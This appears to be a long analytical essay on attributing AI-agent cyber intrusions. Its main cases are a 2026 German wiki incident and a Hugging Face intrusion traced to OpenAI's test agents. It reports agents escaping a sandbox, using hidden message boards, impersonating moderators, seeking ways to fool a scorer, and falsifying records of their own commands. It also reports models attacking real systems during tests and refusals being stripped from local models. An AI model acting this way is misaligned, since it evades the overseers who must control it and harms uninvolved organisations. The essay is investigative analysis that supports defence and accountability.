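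The timing of an intruder's activity used to help show who was behind it. In 2014 the US government charged five Chinese officers whose systems checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and went quiet overnight, at weekends and at lunch. An autonomous agent can work without breaks, so only the few moments when a person steps in still give clues to that person's working hours. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign in an operation run through Anthropic's model Claude. A single victim could hardly infer working hours from six timestamps, but a company that sees thirty such campaigns would have between 120 and 180, which might be enough unless the operators work in shifts.

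Code becomes weaker evidence for the same reason. Researchers tied the spying program Duqu to the makers of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, because the two shared unusual code that wasn't publicly available. Agents mostly download public tools or write what they need on the spot, so similar code in two incidents may mean only that both agents used the same model or the same popular download. Caltagirone and colleagues warn that if investigators group unrelated incidents because they share a public tool, the error grows as they compare later incidents with that group. Typing mistakes in commands also used to suggest something about a person's experience, but an agent's mistakes mostly reflect its model.

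### The home directory that led to Zhuhai

Unit 42 found many of these trails in one place after Hermes Agent, following an order, put its operator's home directory online. Unit 42 considers the exposure accidental because the operator had been careful elsewhere and had emptied folders of attack tools after use.

The files show that the agent ran on DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name, and reached it directly with the operator's key. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent tried one product, found 84 installations but could not break into any of them, and judged the product a poor target. It then surveyed ten product families by itself and chose a workflow tool with 647,017 installations worldwide. It checked about 40 addresses in China, found three running vulnerable versions, and failed to break into any of the three. Unit 42 recovered no instruction from the operator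 after the first one. Separately, the operator manually took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

The agent targeted Chinese systems indiscriminately, but the operator manually returned to a Malaysian government body over several days, using a proxy (an intermediary that conceals where traffic comes from) on later visits. As evidence of the operator's motive, the Malaysian target therefore deserves far more weight than the addresses the agent sampled.

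Unit 42 published less evidence for the operator's identity. It gives two aliases, knaithe and KnYuan, and describes a Chinese-speaking, self-described security researcher in the city of Zhuhai. It cites the person's activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, particularly a tool called 1DayNews. The tool collects reports of new vulnerabilities from 17 sources, filters them with DeepSeek and sends alerts over Telegram. That resembles the setup in the exposed directory, but many hobbyists could have built something similar. Unit 42 does not explain how it linked the GitHub account to the directory or why it places the person in Zhuhai. It also does not give a legal name or say how confident it is.

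The files establish that whoever used this directory ran the agent and carried out the manual attacks. We can only infer that this was one person, that this person owns the GitHub account, and that the account's owner lives in Zhuhai, but these inferences are probably right. A stolen handle would be easy to plant, but to fake all of this evidence, someone would have had to build a working set of keys, histories and logs, use it against more than 460 targets, and then wait for an outsider to notice the open server. OpenAI also told Unit 42 that its safety systems had already flagged and disabled an account that it believes belongs to the campaign, though it has not explained the link.

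The operator sent requests for OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools through a third-party proxy, which Unit 42 says was meant to reduce traceability. This smaller inference is shakier, because neither company offers its services in mainland China and a programmer there might use such a proxy simply to get access. Records that would settle the operator's identity probably exist at DeepSeek, Telegram and FOFA, the Chinese search service that the agent used to find targets. Chinese police could ask DeepSeek and FOFA for them directly, but a foreign victim would find it much harder to get them.

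Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a November 2026 case in which a lone operator in Taiwan ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Although Acronis could examine the whole infrastructure in one environment, it says that any affiliation is unclear and only presumes that the motive was money. Commercial models helped to build the system but refused to carry out the attacks, so the operator switched to locally run models with their refusals removed. The companies behind the commercial models may therefore have records of the building work but not of the attacks. The agents also skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope. An analyst could easily have mistaken that decision for a sign of the operator's politics.

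*Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on the other case, which Malbear Labs named Operation Snowball. During a routine sweep for exposed directories, Malbear found more than 70 transcripts of an agent attacking a telecom company and organisations that the company hosts. When the company's defences blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement. The operator's messages were in Chinese and often as short as "Go on" or "Stop". Malbear called the activity consistent with a Chinese-origin operator and did not link it to a state. The language of the messages probably can't support a stronger conclusion, and even this one may go slightly too far, since people also write Chinese in Taiwan, Singapore and many other places.

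Unit 42's and Malbear's cases were discovered because an operator left files open to the internet, so they don't show how well attribution works against a careful operator.

### What a model provider sees

A company that hosts a model can see how operators use it without needing to find an open directory. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and spent ten days mapping the activity of a group it named GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Anthropic could see the group's activity against many victims at once, which no single victim could. It saw the operators falsely claim to work for security firms, the points where people approved the next stage, and thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this the next day.) It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90%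 of the tactical work.

Anthropic attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group, although it acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. Its 13-page account does not give the evidence for the attribution. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that Anthropic released no indicators, so defenders could not check whether they had been victims too. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that there was not even an "attribution hint". According to a report carried by the AI Incident Database, the news site BleepingComputer asked for technical details and got no answer. The public knowledge base MITRE ATT&CK lists the group more cautiously, as a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

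A company may have decent reasons to withhold such evidence, since publishing it may reveal how the company detects misuse, or expose victims. Rid and Buchanan accept that publication can harm sources, but argue that officials are too secretive, because details make an attribution more credible and let others improve it. In this case, Anthropic's claims about request rates and approval points deserve more trust than its claim of state sponsorship, because a model provider measures request rates and approval points directly. State sponsorship is a strategic judgement that prompts and billing records rarely settle alone, and outsiders had no evidence to test it with.

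In a September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a group called GTG-20006, gives one operator's handle, "JackPoterz", and says that its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. Other investigators can at least search for the handle and compare the behaviour they see with Midnight Blizzard's.

### Planted evidence

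Some adversaries plant evidence. In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* recounts that display monitors went dark, the Wi-Fi failed, and visitors could not print tickets from the website. Within days, analysts noticed code resembling that of several known groups. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned on 14 February that this mixture provided many leads but no conclusion, and might be deliberate.

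The best lead pointed to Lazarus, a group widely linked to North Korea. Microsoft's tools for building Windows programs add a hidden record, the Rich header, that lists which tools produced the program and how many pieces each contributed. Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component had a header identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* says the company's researchers at first concluded that Lazarus was responsible, but its technical write-up on Securelist, the company's research site, says the match felt like a false flag from the beginning.

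The researchers compared the header with the program it belonged to. According to the header, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, from the late 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. The attackers must have copied theirs from a Lazarus file. Another sample confirmed the forgery. It was timestamped less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang and had a genuine header, probably because somebody in a hurry forgot to fake it. The NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre's page *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites the British government, which publicly attributed the attack to Russia in October 2020.

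The fake failed because its makers had changed one feature and left others that contradicted it. Agents make surface features easier to change. An operator can have a model write its comments in Korean, work only during Moscow office hours and sign its files with a rival's handle. Misleading evidence can also arise unintentionally, as in the JADEPUFFER case, where the Bitcoin address in the ransom note matched a documentation example. Researchers can repeat the 2018 check by comparing the suspicious feature with something else the faker would have had to get right. If the notes on the library's server are full of Russian slang, the administrator should check whether the host's login records, the payment for the rented machine and the account behind the messages support the same conclusion. The operator can edit the notes, but would have to fool three separate companies to make those records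 agree.

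## Attributing agents from public traces: the German wiki of 2026

In September 2026, four researchers used a public website's records of its own edits and visitors to trace a large group of agents to OpenAI. They had no subpoena, seized server or help from any company that held account records. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) described about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own, so this attribution from public traces can be compared with the right answer.

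According to Reuters, Von Arx and Slade Byrd found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. It was unusually easy to investigate. DSE wiki was 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so there was little human activity to separate out. It stored every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild most of the pages that a moderator had deleted. It also published its visitors' network addresses. Few victims would have all of this, and not all of those that did would let outsiders read it.

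The posts concerned timed exercises in looking things up on the web, usually with five questions each. In one example, the agents believed they had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, then very short windows for the rest. The agents used the wiki to ask each other for answers and pool results. Von Arx and colleagues' best guess was that OpenAI had set the task internally and meant the agents to read the web but not write to it. The researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

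### How strong each piece of evidence is

Some of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose a name like that, and Von Arx and colleagues also found these agents impersonating the site's moderators. A model can also be mistaken about its maker. In late 2024, DeepSeek's V3 often told users that it was ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained text written by ChatGPT.

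Self-identification can even count slightly in favour of an impostor. A likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, shows why. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of people trying to frame OpenAI would plant its name and that 30% of real groups of OpenAI agents would use it. Finding the name would then roughly triple the odds of an impostor relative to real OpenAI agents. It would also greatly raise the odds of both relative to, say, agents from Google. The names were therefore a good reason to investigate OpenAI, but they were not enough to rule out an impostor.

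About 98.5% of some 17,000 edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This suggests a single operator or at least a shared setup, since thousands of unconnected people would have posted from home connections and a mixture of hosting companies. But it does little to identify the operator. OpenAI rents a lot of computing power from Microsoft, as do many other organisations. Von Arx and colleagues also found agents using Amazon's cloud, the hosting company DigitalOcean and Tor, which may account for some of the remaining 250 or so edits. Microsoft could probably have looked up who was renting each Azure address at the time, but the researchers had no way to make it do so.

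Other page requests came from addresses that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT-User, the tool that opens web pages for ChatGPT. An outsider can copy the tool's label but would find it very hard to receive replies at OpenAI's addresses, so these requests almost certainly passed through OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the tool visits pages when users of ChatGPT or a custom GPT ask for something and does not crawl the web automatically, so anyone with a ChatGPT account could have caused a visit by asking about the wiki. OpenAI similarly warns that the address ranges of some of its other products identify an OpenAI-operated network but not a particular user.

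The edit history contains more than 3,700 agent names, averaging four or five edits each. This looks like thousands of short runs, although one agent may have used several names and several agents may have shared one. A simple script could produce the names, but would have much more difficulty producing the posts, in which agents compared answers to the same timed questions about public statistics. Somebody was evidently giving the same exercises to many agents at once, as developers do when they train or test a model. Outside firms also do this when they evaluate models, usually on a smaller scale.

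The most useful evidence came from visits to the wiki and what the agents did afterwards. Addresses registered to OpenAI first appeared in the log on 21 June. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI addresses visited, and that day accounted for 30% of the activity that Von Arx and colleagues attribute to people at OpenAI. Nobody had yet written publicly about the agents, and 33 people would not open an almost inactive German programming wiki by chance. It looks as though someone had shared the link within the company.

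The timing of the stop is good evidence that OpenAI stopped the agents, but it would not be enough on its own. If the first visit had been equally likely on any of the 30 days, the chance of it falling on one of the last two by coincidence would be one in 15. But the agents became really conspicuous only on 16 June, when their activity jumped, and if OpenAI was bound to notice them in that final week, the chance rises to two in seven. The exercises might also have been due to finish that day, or the moderator's deletions might have made the wiki useless to the agents.

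### An outside customer or an impostor

Two other explanations should be tested properly. An outside customer might have been running OpenAI's models, since Microsoft sells access to them through Azure. Or an impostor might have used a different model, or just a script, and made the posts look like the work of OpenAI's agents.

| Evidence | If OpenAI ran the agents | If a customer ran OpenAI's models on Azure | If an impostor imitated OpenAI |
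|---|---|---|---|
| Names that mention OpenAI | Plausible | Plausible, since the model may know its maker | Almost certain |
| 98.5% of edits from Azure | Likely | Almost certain | Possible, since anyone can rent there |
| Page requests through ChatGPT-User | Plausible | Plausible if the customer also used ChatGPT | Easy to arrange |
| Over 3,700 names, with repeated timed exercises | Likely | Likely only for a firm that trains or tests models | Expensive, with no obvious benefit |
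| Visits from OpenAI's addresses from 21 June | Likely | Likely if OpenAI was investigating the customer | Unlikely unless someone alerted OpenAI |
| Near stop on 22 June | Likely | Likely if OpenAI cut the customer off | A coincidence, or staged |

The impostor explanation fits the evidence poorly. An impostor would have had to produce thousands of plausible posts over a month on a site with almost no readers. A moderator who noticed the names might have complained to OpenAI, which would explain the visits, but OpenAI could not have stopped agents that it neither ran nor supplied with a model. An impostor could have watched the public visitor log and stopped when OpenAI's addresses appeared, but it is hard to see why someone would go to that much trouble and then tell no one about the wiki.

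The customer explanation is much harder to rule out. If OpenAI had caught a customer's agents misbehaving, its staff would probably have looked at the wiki and suspended the account. Outsiders would have seen the same visits, followed by the same halt in the agents' activity. The Azure addresses don't rule it out either, because this explanation already accounts for them.

The content of the posts helps a little in identifying the operator. On 20 June, an agent posted advice about the network restrictions of an OpenAI sandbox, and another agent replied 14 minutes later that the advice had worked. The two were apparently running in the same kind of environment, which Von Arx and colleagues attribute to OpenAI. This favours OpenAI as the operator, because customers often run agents on their own machines, but OpenAI also hosts environments for customers, for example in its cloud coding service.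 The large number of runs and the exam-like exercises also favour OpenAI.

Judging from the public records alone, OpenAI very likely had the power to stop these agents, but it was only fairly likely to be running them. The distinction would hardly have affected whom the wiki's moderator should contact, since OpenAI was the right company under both explanations. It matters much more for blame, because a developer whose customer misused a model is in a different position from one whose own exercise spread to other people's websites.

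### What OpenAI confirmed and what it disputed

When the findings came out, an OpenAI spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's or when the company had learned of them (TechCrunch, *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet*, 2026). On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had turned wiki sites into impromptu message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). This acknowledgement is stronger evidence than anything in the wiki's log, because OpenAI can check its own records and would surely have preferred to report that a customer was responsible.

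OpenAI disputed other points, but these don't affect the attribution. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* notes that OpenAI objected to calling the activity hacking and said it had not reviewed the findings before publication.

It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Von Arx and colleagues believe it was in June, because of the visits. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before September, which could mean June or August. The log shows that people on OpenAI's network opened the wiki in June, but not what they concluded or whom they told. Since the visits came from 33 addresses in one day, it is hard to believe that nobody understood what they were looking at.

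Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) calls the silence a cover-up and points out that OpenAI left the episode out of a reply to Congress on 31 August. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode publicly. Regulators may have known more than the public, since Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI. On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for disclosing such events in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

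The confirmation identifies an organisation, but the public still doesn't know which team set the exercises. Von Arx and colleagues could see only what the agents posted. OpenAI also has the reasoning that its models wrote while working, which would be much better evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

### A different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face

About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, less than three weeks after the wiki went quiet. Von Arx and colleagues thought these were probably a different group from the wiki agents. According to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), this was because the wiki agents had permission to access the web, whereas the Hugging Face attackers had first escaped from a sandbox meant to keep them off it. This difference is better evidence than anything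 the agents chose for themselves, because it comes from how someone set up the runs. The Hugging Face group had also communicated by leaving messages on a package server inside OpenAI, whereas the wiki group used public websites.

Dates help less because the two sets of events overlap. The first known attempt to edit a public wiki was on 11 May, and OpenAI's investigation found that agents began messaging each other internally on 12 May.

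The wiki agents and the agents in the later events also shared a naming habit, but this is weak evidence that they were one group. On 19 June, a wiki agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Mowshowitz thinks the wiki explains the origin of a "zz" prefix already known from the later events. Some agents may have learned the habit from others, but two separate groups running similar models could also have come up with it independently.

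OpenAI also described the two incidents as unrelated. It had an interest in doing so, because it used the distinction to explain why its Hugging Face report left out the wiki, but the difference in web access makes the claim credible. "Different group" here means a different set of runs by the same operator.

### Searching for the same names and phrases elsewhere

Von Arx and colleagues published their data so that anyone could search it, and volunteers began doing so within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to search other sites for the same odd names and repeated phrases. By 10 September, a group of volunteers called Swarmchasers had linked at least 14 websites to likely agent activity, and Von Arx and colleagues had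 added ten sites to their own findings.

Most of these finds were small. Agents made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. Agents also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Nolan reports that Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, connected some of the activity to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The statistics page listed tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news page, and those requests contained the agents' queries about FBI crime data.

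The attribution of these sites is weaker than that of the German wiki. Fortune's headline on Nolan's article called them the work of OpenAI's agents, but Axios reported a day later that most of them had not been traced to any company and that much of the material had not been independently confirmed. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The volunteers usually had the posts but nothing like the visitor log, so they relied mainly on the kind of evidence that was weakest in the German case.

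The rarer a piece of text is, the more a match proves. One page on the German wiki was called "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5". If the same string turned up elsewhere, it would be very unlikely to be a coincidence. A name like "OpenAIResearcher" is weaker evidence because anyone could think of it, and so are the polite stock phrases of language models, which are all over the web. Larger searches also return more chance matches. If a phrase appears by chance on one page in a million, a search of 100 million pages will return about 100 false matches, and an AI agent told to find more sites may report them all as real matches.

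Publication also contaminated the evidence. Since 4 September, a prankster could have copied any of the names, and another company's agent could have picked them up by reading about the case. Curious visitors add their own addresses to the German wiki's log, and anyone who asks ChatGPT to open the site may add a ChatGPT-User request. A match is much more convincing if an independent record, such as a site's edit history, dates it before September.

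How investigators choose where to look can also bias the results. Mowshowitz reports that researchers found message boards partly by asking Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for them if it went rogue. This was a clever way to generate leads, but it would tend to find agents that behave like Sol and miss those that don't, so the list of sites can't be used to estimate what share of stray agents are OpenAI's.

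Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) took a more careful approach in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, looking for shared targets, tactics and timing instead of names. They studied tens of thousands of queries, apparently from agents, in the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Some of these queries were attempts to break into three providers of public data, including an Australian government health site. They linked the attempts on two of the providers to the wiki agents, but not the attempt on the University of New Mexico.

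Shared targets are only modest evidence, because any developer that sets exercises about public statistics will send its agents to the same few sites. The timing is stronger evidence. A distinctive technique appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, and its use collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity, as one would expect if someone had shut down both together. Cable and colleagues traced the technique back to 6 March. They also found similar but simpler requests from November 2025, though they were less confident that the same agents had made them. Similar activity continued to appear as late as 16 September 2026, almost three months after the wiki went quiet. Either the June shutdown did not reach all of these agents, or some of the later requests came from another operator's agents.

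## Comparing the victim's evidence with the operator's records: the Hugging Face intrusion

The researchers who studied the German wiki had to infer from outside what OpenAI could look up. In this intrusion, Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the operator, each held part of the evidence, and for a week neither knew what the other had. They found out almost by accident, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two.

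| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Cuts off the intruder | Does not know that its agents are involved |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion without knowing the model or the operator | |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intruder reached its data |
| 19 | | Starts a separate inquiry after an alert on its own research network |
| 20 | Recognises two credentials, and reports an OpenAI hostname and an outside account | Finds Hugging Face credentials among preserved files and gets in touch |
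| 21 | Says it believes OpenAI had no malicious intent | Announces that its models were responsible |

The date of OpenAI's first enquiry is uncertain by a day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI in August. OpenAI's later technical report gives 17 July.

### How OpenAI came to look

Hugging Face reported the case to law enforcement and then published a disclosure, which said that the agent appeared to be built on a harness for security research. The company thought the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards the attacker had defeated or an open-weight one with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. Investigators who weigh competing hypotheses can't identify the true one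 if they haven't listed it, and the disclosure didn't mention the possibility that the agent had escaped from a developer's own test.

When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July to ask about customer data, it already had reason to ask whether its own agents were involved. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had caught agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages to their sandboxes. Anyone who knew about these events might have connected them to the autonomous agent at Hugging Face after reading about it, but the people who asked about customer data probably didn't know. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could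 have triggered an earlier response.

The 19 July alert concerned unusual use of access rights on OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI, the activity that triggered it was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. But the inquiry led to an earlier ExploitGym run, and then to a storage account on an outside service where agents had been keeping files. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account. OpenAI might not have investigated if its agents had caused no more trouble after 13 July.

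### What the three matches proved

Two parties match indicators when each finds the same trace in its own records. A rare trace is stronger evidence than a common one, as it was on the German wiki.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI asked about, and had found that an attacker had taken them. The replacement alone would prove little, because Hugging Face was also replacing credentials as a precaution. The match is stronger evidence of a single attacker if the two credentials came from inside Hugging Face's production systems, where hardly anyone else could have obtained them. Some of the credentials in this attack belonged to users who had left them on the public internet, and if these two did as well, several unrelated intruders might have picked them up. OpenAI concluded from the match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

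Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. OpenAI refers to the service hosting the account only as Organization 1. The account's credential had leaked publicly, so anyone could have used it. But it is hard to believe that two unrelated intruders both kept Hugging Face material in the same stranger's account between 9 and 13 July.

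The matches leave little doubt that the companies were looking at one incident. They don't show who was behind it, because an outside intruder who had broken into both companies could have left the same traces. OpenAI's records ruled out an outside intruder, because its investigators had reached the storage account from one of OpenAI's own test runs and so already knew whose agents had used it. Neither company could have traced the intrusion to those agents on its own, since OpenAI could link them only to the account, and only Hugging Face could link the account to the intrusion.

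Companies that don't yet trust each other can compare credentials without revealing them. Each computes a hash of the credential, a short code that nobody can practically turn back into the original, and they check whether the hashes match. This method is safe for long random keys but not for hostnames, since someone could hash a list of likely hostnames until one matches.

### Why the hostname did not settle it earlier

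OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the hostname didn't reach the right people until 20 July. Hugging Face may have had it for days before decoding it. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that outside researchers later recovered more than 80,000 pieces of code that the agents had spread across a public link-shortening service. The agents had used hundreds of encoding formats and encrypted some of the pieces. One chain of links referred to OpenAI's Artifactory. Hugging Face confirmed that the pieces matched material from its own investigation.

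The hostname was also ambiguous. A hostname in an intruder's files may belong to the operator, or equally to another victim or the next target, and OpenAI is an obvious target. Someone could also have planted it. Requests from OpenAI's network were ambiguous too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mentions that on 10 July Hugging Face's site rejected some agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so requests from its servers were not suspicious in themselves.

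Even an ambiguous hostname would have been a good reason to call OpenAI, because if OpenAI were another victim, it would want to know too. If Hugging Face could read the hostname on 17 July, OpenAI's enquiry was the ideal time to mention it. The public disclosure had included no hostnames, accounts or addresses, so OpenAI had nothing specific to search for in its logs. Sending one hostname privately to the company it belongs to is much less risky than publishing it.

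### What other firms' machines did to the trail

The agents operated through a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and through other people's accounts and public web tools. Someone tracing network addresses back from Hugging Face would therefore have reached Modal, then its customer, and OpenAI only if that customer had kept useful logs. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that its models had used during the incident, including two that they used only to read data.

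This detour also gave Hugging Face its best evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine on Modal while stopping the intrusion. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, which it checked against its own platform's logs. If the agents had attacked directly from OpenAI's network, they would have left a more revealing address, but Hugging Face might never have seen their logs. The link-shortening service also kept evidence, in links that were still public more than two months later. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such services but didn't know about this collection of links until the outside researchers reported it.

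Hugging Face corrected its first account of these third parties on 30 July, and Dubach lists the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The people who maintain ExploitGym had played no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown party had set up the program on Modal and labelled it CyberGym, after a similar benchmark. The program had an access point that the original CyberGym doesn't provide. Modal said that the intruder had not compromised its platform. A victim who relied on the label would have complained to CyberGym's makers, although it was Modal's customer who could check the machine.

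The operator's first account was incomplete as well. The Record pointed out on 21 July that the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face. OpenAI cited stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face cited a malicious dataset. The later reports include all three, so the companies apparently first described different parts of the same attack.

### What only OpenAI's records could show

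Hugging Face could count actions but had no reliable way to count agents. OpenAI had transcripts of individual runs, including the reasoning the models wrote while they worked. It let three people from outside the company examine about 1,300 of these transcripts. Two were employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third was a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

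Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, including the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face, had used an unauthorised message board on the package server, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. The team estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI ran here with fewer safeguards. It would have been hard to tell the two models apart from Hugging Face's logs, and nobody outside OpenAI could have compared the intruder's behaviour with the research model's, because they had never had access to that model.

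The transcripts also changed the explanation of the motive. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, a reasonable inference because they had opened five datasets apparently connected with such tests. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found another way to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the answers they already had would have been enough.

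A victim could hardly have guessed this, because the stolen files and the order of the commands would look much the same whether the agents wanted solutions or information about the scorer. Hugging Face's mistake about the motive would not have led it to the wrong operator, since both explanations lead to the same one.

### The limits of the METR and Redwood investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they worked almost entirely with data from 7 July onwards. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the main model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they point out. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000.

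OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, so they can support the finding that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but not OpenAI's account of how it discovered this or why it took until 20 July. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and Hugging Face can confirm its side of the exchange. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI for what happened inside the company between 16 and 20 July.

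The transcripts are not entirely trustworthy. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent falsified the record of its own commands. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the board. The investigators therefore could not rule out alterations, though they thought significant ones unlikely.

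Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that took some time to notice, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied. The matches with Hugging Face's evidence support the broad attribution independently of the agents' reading, but the finer claims about motives and coordination depend much more on that reading.

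### Operators that found their own agents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. It began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

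According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents. A random spot check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The search took about a day, but the earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months before anyone looked for it.

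In this investigation, unlike Hugging Face's, Anthropic knew who had operated the agents and had to work out whose systems they had entered. It tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July but at first reached only two, neither of which had detected anything. Without Anthropic's review, those two would probably never have investigated, let alone traced the agents to Anthropic.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident while it was still happening. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. The detection came on 28 July, and Cyber Daily reports that the institute began investigating within an hour. The activity had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July, according to the institute's technical paper as quoted by Willison (2026).

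The institute then reviewed all 122 runs of the test. In 10 of them, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm.

Comparing AISI's ten runs in 122 with Anthropic's six in 141,006 reveals little about which organisation's agents were more dangerous, even though AISI's rate is far higher. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic had not intended its agents to have internet access, and its total covers a much larger collection of tests.

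In this case the operator was the institute, not the developers of the models. One of the agents' targets was the maintainer of a software project who rejected code submitted by an agent. If the maintainer had recognised Mythos 5 and complained to Anthropic, Anthropic would have found nothing in its own test logs. It might have identified the institute from its customer records, but only if the institute used the model through Anthropic's service.

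### An operator that keeps logs, looks and speaks

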